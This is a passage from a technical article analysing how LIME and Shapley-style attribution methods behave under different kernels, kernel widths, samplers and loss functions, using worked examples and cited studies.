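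In the second row, leaving out just the empty mask makes the method inconsistent, because the features are no longer independent. Features 1 and 2 are each on in two of the four masks that keep feature 3 and in two of the three masks that drop it. Each has a coefficient of 5/8 in the surrogate, so together they make its mean prediction $(5/8+5/8)/6=5/24$ higher over the masks without feature 3 than over those with it. The model's actual mean is only 1/12 higher, at 1/3 without feature 3 and 1/4 with it. Feature 3 gets a coefficient of $5/24-1/12=1/8$ to make up the discrepancy.

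A null feature therefore picks up weight only if the other features interact and the weights tie it to them.

The effect can outweigh the rest of the explanation. Suppose the patient with fever and cough also has a rash, which doesn't affect the sickness score. The score is $5z_1+5z_2-8z_1z_2$, so by linearity fever gets $5-8\times5/8=0$, cough also gets 0, and the rash gets $-8\times1/8=-1$. Someone who read this explanation would conclude that only the rash matters. The Shapley values are 1 for fever, 1 for cough and 0 for the rash.

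Under the same seven-mask weighting, a feature's attribution can fall even when all its marginal contributions rise. Suppose Model A outputs $z_1+z_3$ and Model B outputs $z_1+1.1z_3-z_1z_2$. Adding feature 3 raises the output by exactly 1 in Model A and 1.1 in Model B, whatever else is on, so all four of its marginal contributions are higher in Model B. The surrogate fits Model A exactly, so feature 3's attribution there is 1. In Model B it is $1.1-1/8=0.975$.

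Omitting the empty mask matters less as the number of features grows. If the fit weights all non-empty masks equally, a null feature in the model $z_1z_2$ gets a coefficient of $1/\bigl(2(2^M-M-1)\bigr)$, which is 1/8 for three features and about 0.0005 for ten.

The third row fails for a different reason. The anchors fix the surrogate's values at both ends, and the attributions then depend on the balance between small and large masks. Counting only the one-feature masks gives 1/3 for all three features, while counting only the two-feature masks gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Any other anchored weighting by size gives a mixture of these two results. Counting two-feature masks double gives one part of the first and two parts of the second, which is 5/9, 5/9 and −1/9. Only an equal mixture, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, assigns zero to the null feature. Enforcing local accuracy therefore does not guarantee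 consistency, and adding the two constraints to LIME's fit may make it inconsistent where it was consistent before.

### What LIME's default kernels do

The kernel for tables is a product of one factor per feature, because each feature outside the input's range adds 1 to the squared distance and so multiplies the weight by the same amount, regardless of the other features. The sampler also chooses a range for each column independently, so the total weights factor too. With a large sample and no penalty, the default fit for numerical columns is therefore consistent. Garreau and von Luxburg prove separately that columns the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. Their formula for a table coefficient can be rearranged into the difference of means derived above.

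This weighting loses local accuracy. With ten columns and the width in the documentation, each missing feature multiplies the weight by 0.915, which raises the effective probability that a feature is on from 25% to only 27%. Each attribution is therefore an average of the feature's contributions with about a quarter of the other features present. The feature's contribution when all nine others are present, as in the actual input, gets a weight of about seven in a million, compared with 1/10 in the Shapley value.

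Tables also have a source of inaccuracy that no kernel can remove. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two rows whose values fall in the same ranges get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise, so the surrogate cannot match the model on both rows if the model's outputs for them differ. They also report that table explanations violate demand monotonicity, because a coefficient can change sign when the input's own value crosses the boundary of a range. This doesn't contradict consistency, which compares two models at one input, whereas demand monotonicity compares two inputs under one model.

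The cosine kernel for text and images does not factor across features. With three features and the default width, a mask that removes one feature has a weight of 0.764. If the weights factored, a mask that removes two would have a weight of $0.764^2=0.583$, but the kernel gives 0.240. How much this matters depends on the sampler.

Image LIME keeps each superpixel independently with probability 1/2, so all masks are equally likely and only the kernel departs from the factored form. For the function $z_1z_2$ with one null superpixel, that superpixel receives an attribution of about 0.008. With eight null superpixels, each receives about 0.001.

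Text LIME's sampler, which draws every number of deletions from one upwards equally often, does not factor either, since a mask that drops one word is likely to have dropped others. But the method would be consistent, and would give null words exactly zero, if the sampler also drew zero deletions as often as any other number and the kernel weighted all masks equally. With three words, for example, the full and empty masks would each have a weight of 1/4 and the other six masks 1/12. The fit to $z_1z_2$ then has coefficients 1/2, 1/2 and 0. For a null word, the correction for the other features cancels the difference in means, for any number of words and any model.

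The actual text sampler always deletes at least one word, so the full document enters the fit only as the single row that the software adds. Without that row, and with a very large kernel width, a null word gets a coefficient of $-1/(M(M-1))$ when the model is $z_1z_2$. At the default width, the coefficient is about −0.17 for a document of three distinct words and −0.008 for one of ten. Mardaoui and Garreau prove more generally that for models that multiply indicators of whether words are present, a null word's coefficient shrinks at least as fast as $1/M$ when the width is large.

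They also tested a small decision tree on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The tree outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs with default settings, the coefficients were large for those three words and near zero for the others.

The next table compares the default settings on $z_1z_2$ with ten features, eight of them null. For tabular data, a feature is "on" when its column's value is in the same range as the input's. The values are large-sample limits without a penalty.

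| Setting | Features 1 and 2, each | Null features, each | Value at the input (model: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.65 | −0.008 | 0.88 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Tables | 0.27 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

On this model, LIME violates local accuracy by far more than it violates consistency. The text surrogate misses the model's output by 0.12, while the weight of a word with no effect is off by 0.008. If each of a word's contributions rose by 0.008 between two versions of a text classifier, LIME would hide the rise only if the interaction between two other words changed by 1, the whole range of a probability. Sampling noise is more likely than such a reversal to mislead anyone who compares classifiers on documents of ordinary length.

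The attributions to irrelevant words are small relative to the interaction, but not always relative to the other coefficients in the list. Suppose a ten-word note contains "fever" and "cough", and a model computes the sickness score from those two words, with an interaction of −8 that nearly cancels their separate effects. Text LIME then gives fever and cough about −0.24 each and every irrelevant word about 0.06. The irrelevant words' coefficients are a quarter the size of those for fever and cough, which have the opposite sign from their Shapley values of 1. This sign difference is not evidence of inconsistency. Fever lowers the score of a patient who has a cough, so a consistent weighting that emphasizes masks close to the full input would also give fever a negative value.

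### Least-square values in game theory

Game theorists were fitting additive functions to games long before LIME. They call the solutions least-square values and usually require the shares to add up to $v(N)$. Because a game has $v(\varnothing)=0$, this requirement imposes both anchors. In 1988, Charnes and colleagues solved this problem for positive weights that depend only on group size, and found the Shapley value as one case.

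Faigle and Grabisch generalise the connection. They prove that every least-squares problem with linear constraints gives a linear allocation rule, and that every linear rule is the solution to some such problem. Even a rule that gives all the credit to null players therefore solves some least-squares problem, so deriving an attribution from least squares is not a reason to prefer it. The weights and constraints determine its properties.

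They also correct an earlier claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the weighted problem has a unique solution for any choice of weights. The solution is unique for positive weights, but not in general. Anyone implementing their method should note that the weights their own paper prints for the Shapley value are the reciprocals of the correct ones. With four players, the printed formula gives groups of one, two and three players weights in the ratio 1:2:1, whereas the Shapley kernel gives 2:1:2. For a game that has value 1 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, the printed weights assign 1/8 to the fourth player, who contributes nothing. With three players, the error doesn't change the result because both versions weight all intermediate groups equally.

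Covert and colleagues compare which of the Shapley value's axioms different summaries satisfy. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, and the two extreme rules that measure a single contribution all treat interchangeable features equally and give null features zero. All four are also additive across models, and give a feature the same attribution in any two models where its marginal contributions are the same. Of the four, only the Shapley value distributes exactly $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Covert and colleagues also show that different additive fits satisfy different sets of these axioms. This matches the seven-mask weighting above, which is additive and symmetric but does not give null features zero.

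A last result from this literature explains why the anchored weighting in the third row of the four-way table had to fail. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, study rules that are efficient, linear and symmetric. An anchored fit with positive weights by size has all three properties. Every such rule has the form

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}a_{|S|}\,v(S)+\sum_{S\not\ni i}b_{|S|}\,v(S),\qquad a_M=\frac1M,\qquad b_k=-\frac{k}{M-k}\,a_k ,$$

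where $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $k$ runs from 1 to $M-1$. The numbers $a_1,\dots,a_{M-1}$ are free, so local accuracy, linearity and symmetry leave a good deal of choice.

Consistency removes it. If $i$ is null, $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $v(S)$ are equal, and their coefficients must cancel for $i$ to get zero in every model. That requires $b_k=-a_{k+1}$, and hence

$$a_k=\frac{M-k}{k}\,a_{k+1}.$$

Since $a_M$ is known, this determines all the others in turn. With three features, $a_3=1/3$, $a_2=1/6$ and $a_1=1/3$, which are the weights in the Shapley formula. Doubling the weight of two-feature masks gives $a_2=2/9$. In the model $z_1z_2$, feature 3 would then get $a_3=1/3$ from the full mask and $b_2=-4/9$ from the mask $\{1,2\}$, for a total of −1/9. Any other anchored weighting by size either reproduces the Shapley values or gives some null feature a non-zero attribution.

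## Choosing the kernel width: when weights vanish or change sign

Consistency can't be used to choose the kernel width, because a kernel that factors across features satisfies it at every width. But the width can determine whether a feature's attribution is positive, zero or negative.

### The sickness score at different widths

Suppose LIME explains the sickness score of the patient with fever and cough, drawing the four masks equally often and multiplying a mask's weight by $q$ for each feature it removes. The full mask then has a weight of 1, each one-symptom mask $q$, and the empty mask $q^2$. Since these weights factor, fever's attribution is an average of its two marginal contributions. Its contribution of 5, in a patient without a cough, gets a weight of $q/(1+q)$. Its contribution of −3, in a patient with one, gets $1/(1+q)$. Cough's attribution is the same by symmetry:

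$$\varphi_{\text{fever}}=\varphi_{\text{cough}}=\frac{5q-3}{1+q}.$$

The intercept is $8/(1+q)^2$ and the local prediction gap is $8q^2/(1+q)^2$. In LIME's code for tabular data, a kernel width $\sigma$ corresponds to $q=e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which gives the widths in the second column.

| $q$ | Kernel width | Fever, cough | Intercept (model: 0) | Local prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
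| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0, 0 | 3.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | −1.4, −1.4 | 5.12 | 0.32 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | −3, −3 | 8 | 0 |

At $q=0.6$ the surrogate predicts 3.125 for every patient. A reader would conclude that neither symptom matters, although curing either one would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5.

All of these attributions are calculated correctly. A very wide kernel averages a feature's contributions over all sets of the other features, which gives 1, while a very narrow one measures the effect of removing just that feature from the actual input, which is −3. The two values differ only because the symptoms interact.

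No kernel width makes the surrogate locally accurate, as is true of every weighting that factors. Narrowing the kernel closes the prediction gap at the input but pushes the intercept further from 0. Choosing the width by this gap alone would therefore select the narrowest kernel, which gives the worst total, −6 instead of 2.

The attribution also depends on how often LIME draws each mask. For tables, LIME keeps each feature with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, which changes the attribution to $(15q-3)/(1+3q)$. This crosses zero at a width of 0.56 and approaches 3 for wide kernels. At the default width for two columns, 1.06, each symptom gets 2.26.

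### What happens as the kernel narrows

Garreau and von Luxburg derived a general formula for LIME's table coefficients in the limit of many samples and no penalty. Suppose each column has $r$ ranges, and let $\bar v$ be the weighted mean output over all masks and $\bar v_i^{+}$ the weighted mean over masks that keep feature $i$. In this notation, their formula is

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1+(r-1)q}{(r-1)q}\,\bigl(\bar v_i^{+}-\bar v\bigr).$$

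For a very wide kernel, $q$ is 1. With quartile ranges, the coefficient is then 4/3 times the increase in mean output when the column's value stays in its range.

When the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight is on the full mask, so both means approach $v(N)$ and their difference shrinks in proportion to $q$. The factor multiplying this difference grows in proportion to $1/q$, so the product approaches $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, the effect of removing only feature $i$, as in the sickness score.

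Garreau and von Luxburg state that every coefficient tends to zero as the kernel width does. This contradicts their own result for linear models, where LIME's coefficients do not depend on the width. But their experiments do show coefficients of zero at the smallest widths. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regressor trained on a data set of wines, using 1,000 samples per run and 100 runs at each width. They kept the software's default ridge penalty. At small widths, the sample weights become so tiny that this penalty outweighs the weighted squared errors and shrinks every coefficient to zero.

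Even without a penalty, a normal run would rarely reach the theoretical limit, because the limit depends on masks that remove a single feature. With ten columns, such masks make up about 0.003% of the draws, so only about 13% of runs with 5,000 samples contain even one. The image sampler also rarely draws them. The text sampler draws each number of deletions equally often, so for a document of 20 distinct words, about 250 of the 5,000 masks delete exactly one word.

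At intermediate kernel widths, attributions can change sign, as the third feature's coefficient does in the wine experiment when the width grows. Garreau and von Luxburg call this worrying because such a coefficient may be among the largest. They advise wide kernels and consider the default width satisfactory, since its square grows with the number of columns. Wide kernels avoid unstable fits, but the resulting coefficients mostly describe inputs that fall in the same range as the explained input for only about a quarter of the features.

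### Cancellation in linear models

A linear model has no interactions between columns, so an explanation of it should not depend on the kernel. For LIME's default table kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that it doesn't. A column's attribution is its coefficient in the model times

$$\bigl(\text{mean value in the input's range}\bigr)-\bigl(\text{average of the means in the other ranges}\bigr).$$

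The attribution is therefore proportional to the model's coefficient, whatever the width. But the second factor, the mean of the input's range minus the average of the other ranges' means, can be zero. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input's value is just above 0. With four ranges, the range means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the factor is 2.5 − (−2.5/3), or about 3.33. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the attribution vanishes however large the coefficient is. In an experiment with a ten-column linear model, changing from four ranges to five brought all ten attributions close to zero.

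This cancellation comes from the masked outputs, so no kernel can remove it. Replacing the value with one from another range does not change the average output, so the column's marginal contributions, and therefore its Shapley value, are zero.

The width itself can cause a cancellation if the kernel weights each sampled row by its Euclidean distance from the input, instead of by how many columns have left their range. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this variant of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*, assuming normally distributed columns with a common standard deviation. For a linear model, a column's attribution is again its coefficient times the difference between its mean inside the input's range and its mean outside, but both means now depend on the width.

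Suppose the model outputs the value of a single column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input's value is 0.5, which falls in the quartile range from 0 to 0.67. Their formula gives an attribution of 0.41 at a kernel width of 5, zero at 0.69 and −0.27 at 0.3. The negative sign is misleading, since the output rises with the column. It occurs because 0.5 is closer to the top of the range than to the bottom. With a narrow kernel, the rows outside the range that still carry weight lie mostly just above 0.67, so the mean outside the range is higher than the mean inside.

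If $x$ is the input's value, $m$ the midpoint of its range, and $\mu$ and $s$ the column's mean and standard deviation, the attribution vanishes at the width

$$\sigma_{\text{crit}}=s\,\sqrt{\frac{x-m}{m-\mu}}.$$

Such a width exists only if the midpoint lies between the column's mean and the input's value. With quartile ranges, this holds for about 24% of normally distributed values. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the model $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight other columns that the model ignores. At a width of 1, the theoretical attributions of the two relevant columns are about 11.4 and −4.1, although both columns affect the output equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, only the second of these two attributions vanishes.

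The two analyses differ in several ways. In the later one, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the width no longer cancels a coefficient because of how LIME draws values within each range. But their later result holds for any choice of those sampling parameters, so the measure of distance must be responsible. LIME's default kernel gives all values outside the range the same weight, however far away they are, so narrowing it cannot give extra weight to values just above the range. Anyone who writes an explainer with ranges should use the same equal weighting, since a kernel based on distances between rows can give a linear model attributions of the wrong sign.

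### Text: a small change of width reverses a list

Text LIME does not divide words into ranges, so it avoids the cancellation caused by the number of ranges. If each word adds a fixed amount to the output, the kernel width doesn't matter either. But text models often don't work this way, even when they look linear. Many classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF values, which multiply a word's frequency in the document by its rarity in the corpus. The usual version rescales these values to make their squares sum to 1, so deleting one word increases the values of the rest.

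Mardaoui and Garreau show that for a model that is linear in TF-IDF values and a very wide kernel, a word's attribution is roughly 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. The factor is not 1 because the TF-IDF values are rescaled. In 100 runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words, the attributions matched this prediction well, so the width seems to matter little for such models.

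The kernel width matters more when words interact. Mardaoui and Garreau plot the attribution of the word "came" in one document against the width. The attribution is negative near 10 and positive above 20, in the units of the LIME software, where the default is 25. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory.

The ten-word note from the discussion of default kernels, in which only "fever" and "cough" affect the output, shows how close to the default such a reversal can be. Without a penalty and with many samples, text LIME gives these attributions:

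| Kernel width | Fever, cough (each) | Irrelevant words (each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.80 | 0.09 |
| 25 (default) | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| 29 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| infinite | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| *Shapley values* | *1* | *0* |

At a width of 29, every irrelevant word ranks above the two words that determine the score. A user who saw only this list could not tell that the model responds to symptoms. The symptoms' attributions vanish because 5 and −3 average out, as before.

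For text, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients stabilize once the number of samples is large enough, but the number their theorem requires grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$ as the kernel width $\nu$ (in the paper's units) shrinks. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is $e^{160}$. Far fewer samples suffice in their experiments, so the bound is loose, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a run with 5,000 samples.

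### Experiments on trained models

Several experiments suggest that interactions in real models are strong enough for the width to matter. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on the wine data. They turned off the division into ranges, so the coefficients are slopes for the columns themselves, and they limited each explanation to four features. All attributions for the wine they examined were zero at a width of 0.1, and the ranking of the features differed between widths of 0.75 and 100. They describe 0.75 as the default, but the documented default for the 13 columns here is about 2.7, which lies between those two widths.

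They also measured the surrogate's fit with $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. For the two wines they plot, $R^2$ never exceeded 60% at any width, and it did not always rise as the kernel widened. At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight was on the input itself, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Widening the kernel kept the explanation from collapsing, but the linear surrogate was still inadequate.

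The wine experiment has no correct answer to compare with, but Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* uses simulated data for which the correct slopes are known. In one simulation, a random forest learns an outcome that follows a wave-like curve in one feature. At the chosen point, the curve has a slope of −4.5. LIME recovered this slope at a width of 0.08, but at a width of 2 it gave 0.64 on average, because the surrogate was fitting a straight line to the whole wave.

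In another of Kopper's simulations, a feature has a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. Kernel widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 gave the right slope on either side. At larger widths, the estimates moved towards the average slope of 2.5, which is wrong on both sides. At widths below 0.1, the coefficients varied wildly over 100 repeated runs. The range of good widths was narrower for a more complicated curve. For a globally linear model, any width worked unless it was very small, in line with the theory.

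In these simulations, the slope changes because the curve bends, while the sickness score's attributions change because features interact. In both cases, the model is not additive or not linear within the region the kernel covers. A user who sees a coefficient change with the kernel width cannot tell from that alone whether curvature or interaction is responsible.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured how often signs change. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit data, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and explained its predictions for the rest. They set the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of applicants, a common rule of thumb, and then to half that distance. Halving the width, a setting few users would think to report, changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Some of those coefficients may have been close to zero,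 where sampling noise alone can change the sign, and comparing two widths cannot separate that noise from the effect of the width.

### Drawing samples nearby instead of reweighting them

One proposed remedy, S-LIME by Gaudel and colleagues, draws all samples close to the input and weights them equally. LIME draws its masks without regard to the kernel width and then down-weights the distant ones, which leaves almost nothing to fit when the kernel is narrow. For images, S-LIME lets a feature be partly present. It draws each feature's level uniformly between $1-\sigma$ and 1 and fades the corresponding patch towards black to match. For tables, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each column. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's slopes at the input instead of going to zero.

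S-LIME gives good results for smooth models. On Compas, a data set about criminal defendants, Gaudel and colleagues explained a logistic regression whose important features they knew. S-LIME found all of them, and LIME found 52% on average. For a decision tree on the same data, S-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%. Trees are piecewise constant, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere, and S-LIME with a small $\sigma$ correctly returns zeros, which are useless as explanations. The method also can't be used for text, because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between.

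S-LIME also does better on $R^2$, for instance scoring 0.84 against LIME's 0.55 for the image network AlexNet on Cifar10. This is weaker evidence than the recovery of known features, because any smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a method that can sample arbitrarily close to the input can reach a high $R^2$ almost by construction. Gaudel and colleagues say that S-LIME is strictly more faithful except on piecewise constant models, but for the network VGG16 on handwritten digits, they report an $R^2$ of 0.57 for LIME and 0.56 for S-LIME.

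With local sampling, attributions still depend on the width. Suppose two image patches had the same outputs as the two symptoms, and the model responded to fading according to $5z_1+5z_2-8z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. S-LIME's attribution for each patch would be $4\sigma-3$. This is 1 when $\sigma$ is 1, zero when $\sigma$ is 0.75, and approaches −3 as $\sigma$ approaches 0, the same values that reweighting produced. When $\sigma$ is 0.75, the surrogate's output at the input still differs from the model's by 1.125. S-LIME prevents the collapse at small widths, but the user must still choose $\sigma$, the shape of the distribution and the colour towards which patches fade.

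More recent work on tabular data combines local sampling with a more flexible surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared three methods at six kernel widths on five data sets, explaining a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network. LEMON, an earlier method, keeps the linear surrogate but draws samples from a ball around the input, with distances distributed to match the kernel. Their own method, HF-LIME, uses the same samples but fits a piecewise linear surrogate that can include interactions. They also mention GLIME, by Tan, Tian and Li, which they say uses a locally unbiased sampling strategy.

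Shrestha and colleagues measured error as the root mean square difference between surrogate and model over 50,000 new samples. On average, LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% below. LEMON's gain is more relevant here because it comes from the sampling alone. For the random forest on the diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. At LIME's default width, however, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME for the neural network on the breast cancer data (0.228 against 0.287), which contradicts the paper's claim that HF-LIME consistently did best.

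These numbers cannot identify the best width, because each width has its own test samples. The output usually varies little in a narrow neighbourhood, so even a constant surrogate can have a small error there. The comparison also puts LIME at a disadvantage at large widths, because the test samples spread out as the width grows, while LIME draws its samples from the same distribution at every width. Much of its error there probably comes from extrapolation. For the neural network on the breast cancer data, its error at the default width is 0.985, although a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5.

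A surrogate that fits better does not necessarily give better attributions. HF-LIME builds its surrogate from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise linearly on the other, and it combines the coefficients of all hinges that involve a feature. If this means adding them, a feature with a linear effect can receive an attribution of zero. For example, $x-t = \max(0, x-t) - \max(0, t-x)$, and the coefficients 1 and −1 sum to zero.

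### Tuning the width to stability or fit

The other remedy keeps LIME's procedure and searches for a suitable width. Kopper suggests the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable from run to run, because narrower kernels are noisy and wider ones are less local. The user still has to decide how much variation counts as stable. The chosen width also depends on the number of samples, because more samples make narrower kernels stable. For a model like the sickness score, a user with more computing power could end up with a narrower kernel and an attribution of the opposite sign.

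Gaudel and colleagues describe a related method, OptiLIME, which seeks the best compromise between stability and $R^2$ for each input. Its developers found that explanations become less stable as the width shrinks. Choosing a compromise requires deciding how much stability to trade for a higher $R^2$, and neither local accuracy nor consistency determines that.

Gaudel and colleagues choose the width with the highest $R^2$. In their time-series experiments, the explanations that fitted best also overlapped most with the regions known to be important, which supports using $R^2$ when the important regions are unknown. But the best width varied from input to input. For three series classified by the same neural network, S-LIME's best values of $\sigma$ were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Kopper objects that goodness of fit is a poor guide for very narrow kernels, because many different surrogates fit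 well when the kernel covers little more than one point.

Choosing the width by fit can also break consistency, even if every candidate width is consistent on its own. Fever's marginal contributions are the same in the sickness score and in the earlier variant, where cough alone scores 9 and both symptoms together score 6. Suppose the search considers two kernels, $q=1$ and $q=0.25$, with all four masks equally likely.

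| | $R^2$ at $q=1$ | $R^2$ at $q=0.25$ | Kernel chosen | Fever's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score | 0.11 | 0.28 | $q=0.25$ | −1.4 |
| Variant with stronger cough | 0.62 | 0.46 | $q=1$ | 1 |

Cough's larger effect makes the wide kernel fit better, and the change of kernel moves fever's attribution from −1.4 to 1. Someone comparing the two models would conclude that the second had reversed its response to fever, when that response is identical. If the same kernel had been used for both models, fever's attribution would not have changed. A user who wants to compare versions of a model should therefore choose one width in advance and use it for all of them, even if some of the surrogates then fit less well.

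## Choosing the loss: when the fit has more than one answer

The kernel width sets the weight of each mask, but even with a fixed width, several surrogates with different attributions may fit the masked outputs equally well. Under LIME's squared loss, this happens only when the sample contains too few masks or an unsuitable set of them. Under absolute error, which sums the sizes of the errors without squaring them, it can happen even when the fit uses every mask.

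### When squared loss gives a single answer

Suppose two surrogates both reach the smallest possible weighted squared error. They must then have the same value on every mask with positive weight, because otherwise a surrogate halfway between them would have a smaller error. Their coefficients can still differ if some numbers $c_0,\dots,c_M$, not all zero, satisfy

$$c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}c_i z_i=0$$

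on every positively weighted mask. Adding these numbers to the coefficients changes nothing that the loss depends on. If no such numbers exist, the solution is unique.

The fit can have a unique solution only if there are at least $M+1$ distinct masks, where $M$ is the number of features, because the surrogate has $M+1$ coefficients. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) sets up the fit as a matrix with a column of ones for the intercept, a column for each feature and a row for each distinct mask. Repeated masks don't count towards the minimum because drawing a mask again can change its weight but adds no row.

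The masks must also separate the features, meaning that no feature's column equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the other features' columns. Suppose there are four features and we use the six masks that keep exactly two of them. That is more than the required five masks, and no two features are always on together. But $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4$ is 2 in all six, so adding 1 to every attribution and subtracting 2 from the intercept leaves the fit unchanged. Including the full mask, as LIME's software always does, removes this ambiguity.

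With too few samples, the fit can have more than one answer. Suppose the sample for the sickness score contains only the patient with both symptoms, who scores 2, and the patient with fever alone, who scores 5. Cough then gets −3, but fever's attribution and the intercept only have to add up to 5. Fever could get 5 with an intercept of 0, or −20 with an intercept of 25.

More samples fix that problem, but they don't help if the sampler always keeps or drops two features together. If it does this with fever and cough, the only outputs are 0 and 2. The attributions (1, 1), (5, −3) and (100, −98) all fit perfectly, because the masks determine only the sum of the two attributions. A custom sampler that never splits a name such as "New York" would have the same effect on its two words. The solution is to treat the two features as one and report the sum.

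In thousands of draws, LIME's default samplers almost always separate every pair of features. A more realistic danger is drawing too few masks when the features are small and therefore numerous. To explain images of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee treated each pixel as a feature, up to 784 per image, and drew 50,000 samples. LIME's default for images is 1,000 samples, which is only slightly more than the number of coefficients such a fit can have.

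Random sampling can fail to determine a single solution at any sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point this out in *Shapley Values* for a sampled fit that imposes both anchors, and conclude that the estimate cannot be called unbiased because it isn't always well defined. The probability of failure falls quickly as the number of draws grows. With three features and the Shapley kernel, the fit fails only if every draw is the same mask or its complement, which has a probability of 1 in 81 for five draws and 1 in 19,683 for ten.

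A LIME user may not notice when the fit has more than one answer, because the software's ridge penalty always selects one solution. But the Lasso's minimum may not be unique when variables outnumber observations (Tibshirani, 2012, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*).

### Absolute error on the sickness score

Absolute error is attractive because a single odd output affects the fit less than it does under squared loss. LIME doesn't use it, but its general objective doesn't specify the loss, so someone writing a similar explainer might. Lundberg and Lee motivate squared loss by observing that a Shapley value is a difference of means and that the mean of a set of numbers minimises squared error. The median minimises absolute error, and an even number of values can have an interval of medians. For 0 and 10, any number from 0 to 10 gives the same total absolute error.

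The same thing happens with the sickness score, even when all four masks count equally. Let $e(S)=v(S)-g(S)$ be the error for a patient with the symptoms in $S$. In the combination

$$e(\varnothing)-e(\{\text{fever}\})-e(\{\text{cough}\})+e(\{\text{fever},\text{cough}\})=0-5-5+2=-8,$$

the surrogate's coefficients cancel. The −8 is the interaction between the symptoms, and no additive surrogate can reduce it. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 8. They add up to exactly 8 whenever the surrogate is nowhere too low for the patients with neither or both symptoms, and nowhere too high for those with one.

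Many surrogates meet this condition:

| Fever, cough | Intercept | Value for neither, fever, cough, both (model: 0, 5, 5, 2) | Sizes of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0, 5, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| 5, −3 | 0 | 0, 5, −3, 2 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| −3, 5 | 0 | 0, −3, 5, 2 | 0, 8, 0, 0 |
| −3, −3 | 8 | 8, 5, 5, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Every pair of attributions between −3 and 5 reaches the minimum with a suitable intercept. These limits are each symptom's smallest and largest marginal contributions, so this loss does not determine how to average them. Squared loss does, because it is 16 for four errors of 2 but 64 for a single error of 8.

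*Analysis of A Nonsmooth Optimization Approach to Robust Estimation* (2014) gives a general condition for minimizing absolute error, which helps explain the ties. To meet it, a surrogate that fits no mask exactly must be too high on as many masks as it is too low on, and each feature must occur equally often in both groups. The surrogate in the last row of the table meets this condition because it is too high on the masks with neither symptom and both symptoms, and too low on the two masks with only one, so each symptom occurs once in each group. Raising fever's coefficient slightly increases one error and decreases another by the same amount, so the total absolute error stays the same.

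Requiring the surrogate to match the model's output at the input doesn't restore uniqueness. Both (5, −3) and (−3, −3) give 2 for the patient with both symptoms, and so does (1, 1) if its intercept is 0. Also requiring the intercept to equal $v(\varnothing)=0$ rules out (−3, −3) but leaves every pair from (5, −3) to (−3, 5) that sums to 2. These pairs are exactly the weighted averages over the two orders of adding the symptoms, including the rule that always adds fever first. The Shapley kernel doesn't restore uniqueness either, since with two features it only imposes these two constraints and weights the other two masks equally. Squared loss selects (1, 1) from this set by making the two remaining errors equal.

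Unequal weights can break the tie, but not in a useful way. The lowest-loss solution then fits three masks exactly and puts the whole error of 8 on the mask with the smallest weight. With LIME's sampler for tables, which keeps each feature a quarter of the time, that is the empty mask at kernel widths below about 0.67 and the full mask above it. As the width rises past that point, both attributions jump from −3 to 5. At the default width of 1.06, the surrogate therefore gives 10 instead of 2 at the input, which is the one prediction it is meant to explain.

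### Probability, log-odds or class label

The loss compares the surrogate with $v(S)$, so the fit also depends on the scale of $v(S)$. LIME normally explains a classifier's probability $p$. Covert and colleagues treat choosing what to explain as separate from choosing how to remove features, and mention the log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, as an alternative to $p$. A user could also explain the class label, coded as 1 or 0.

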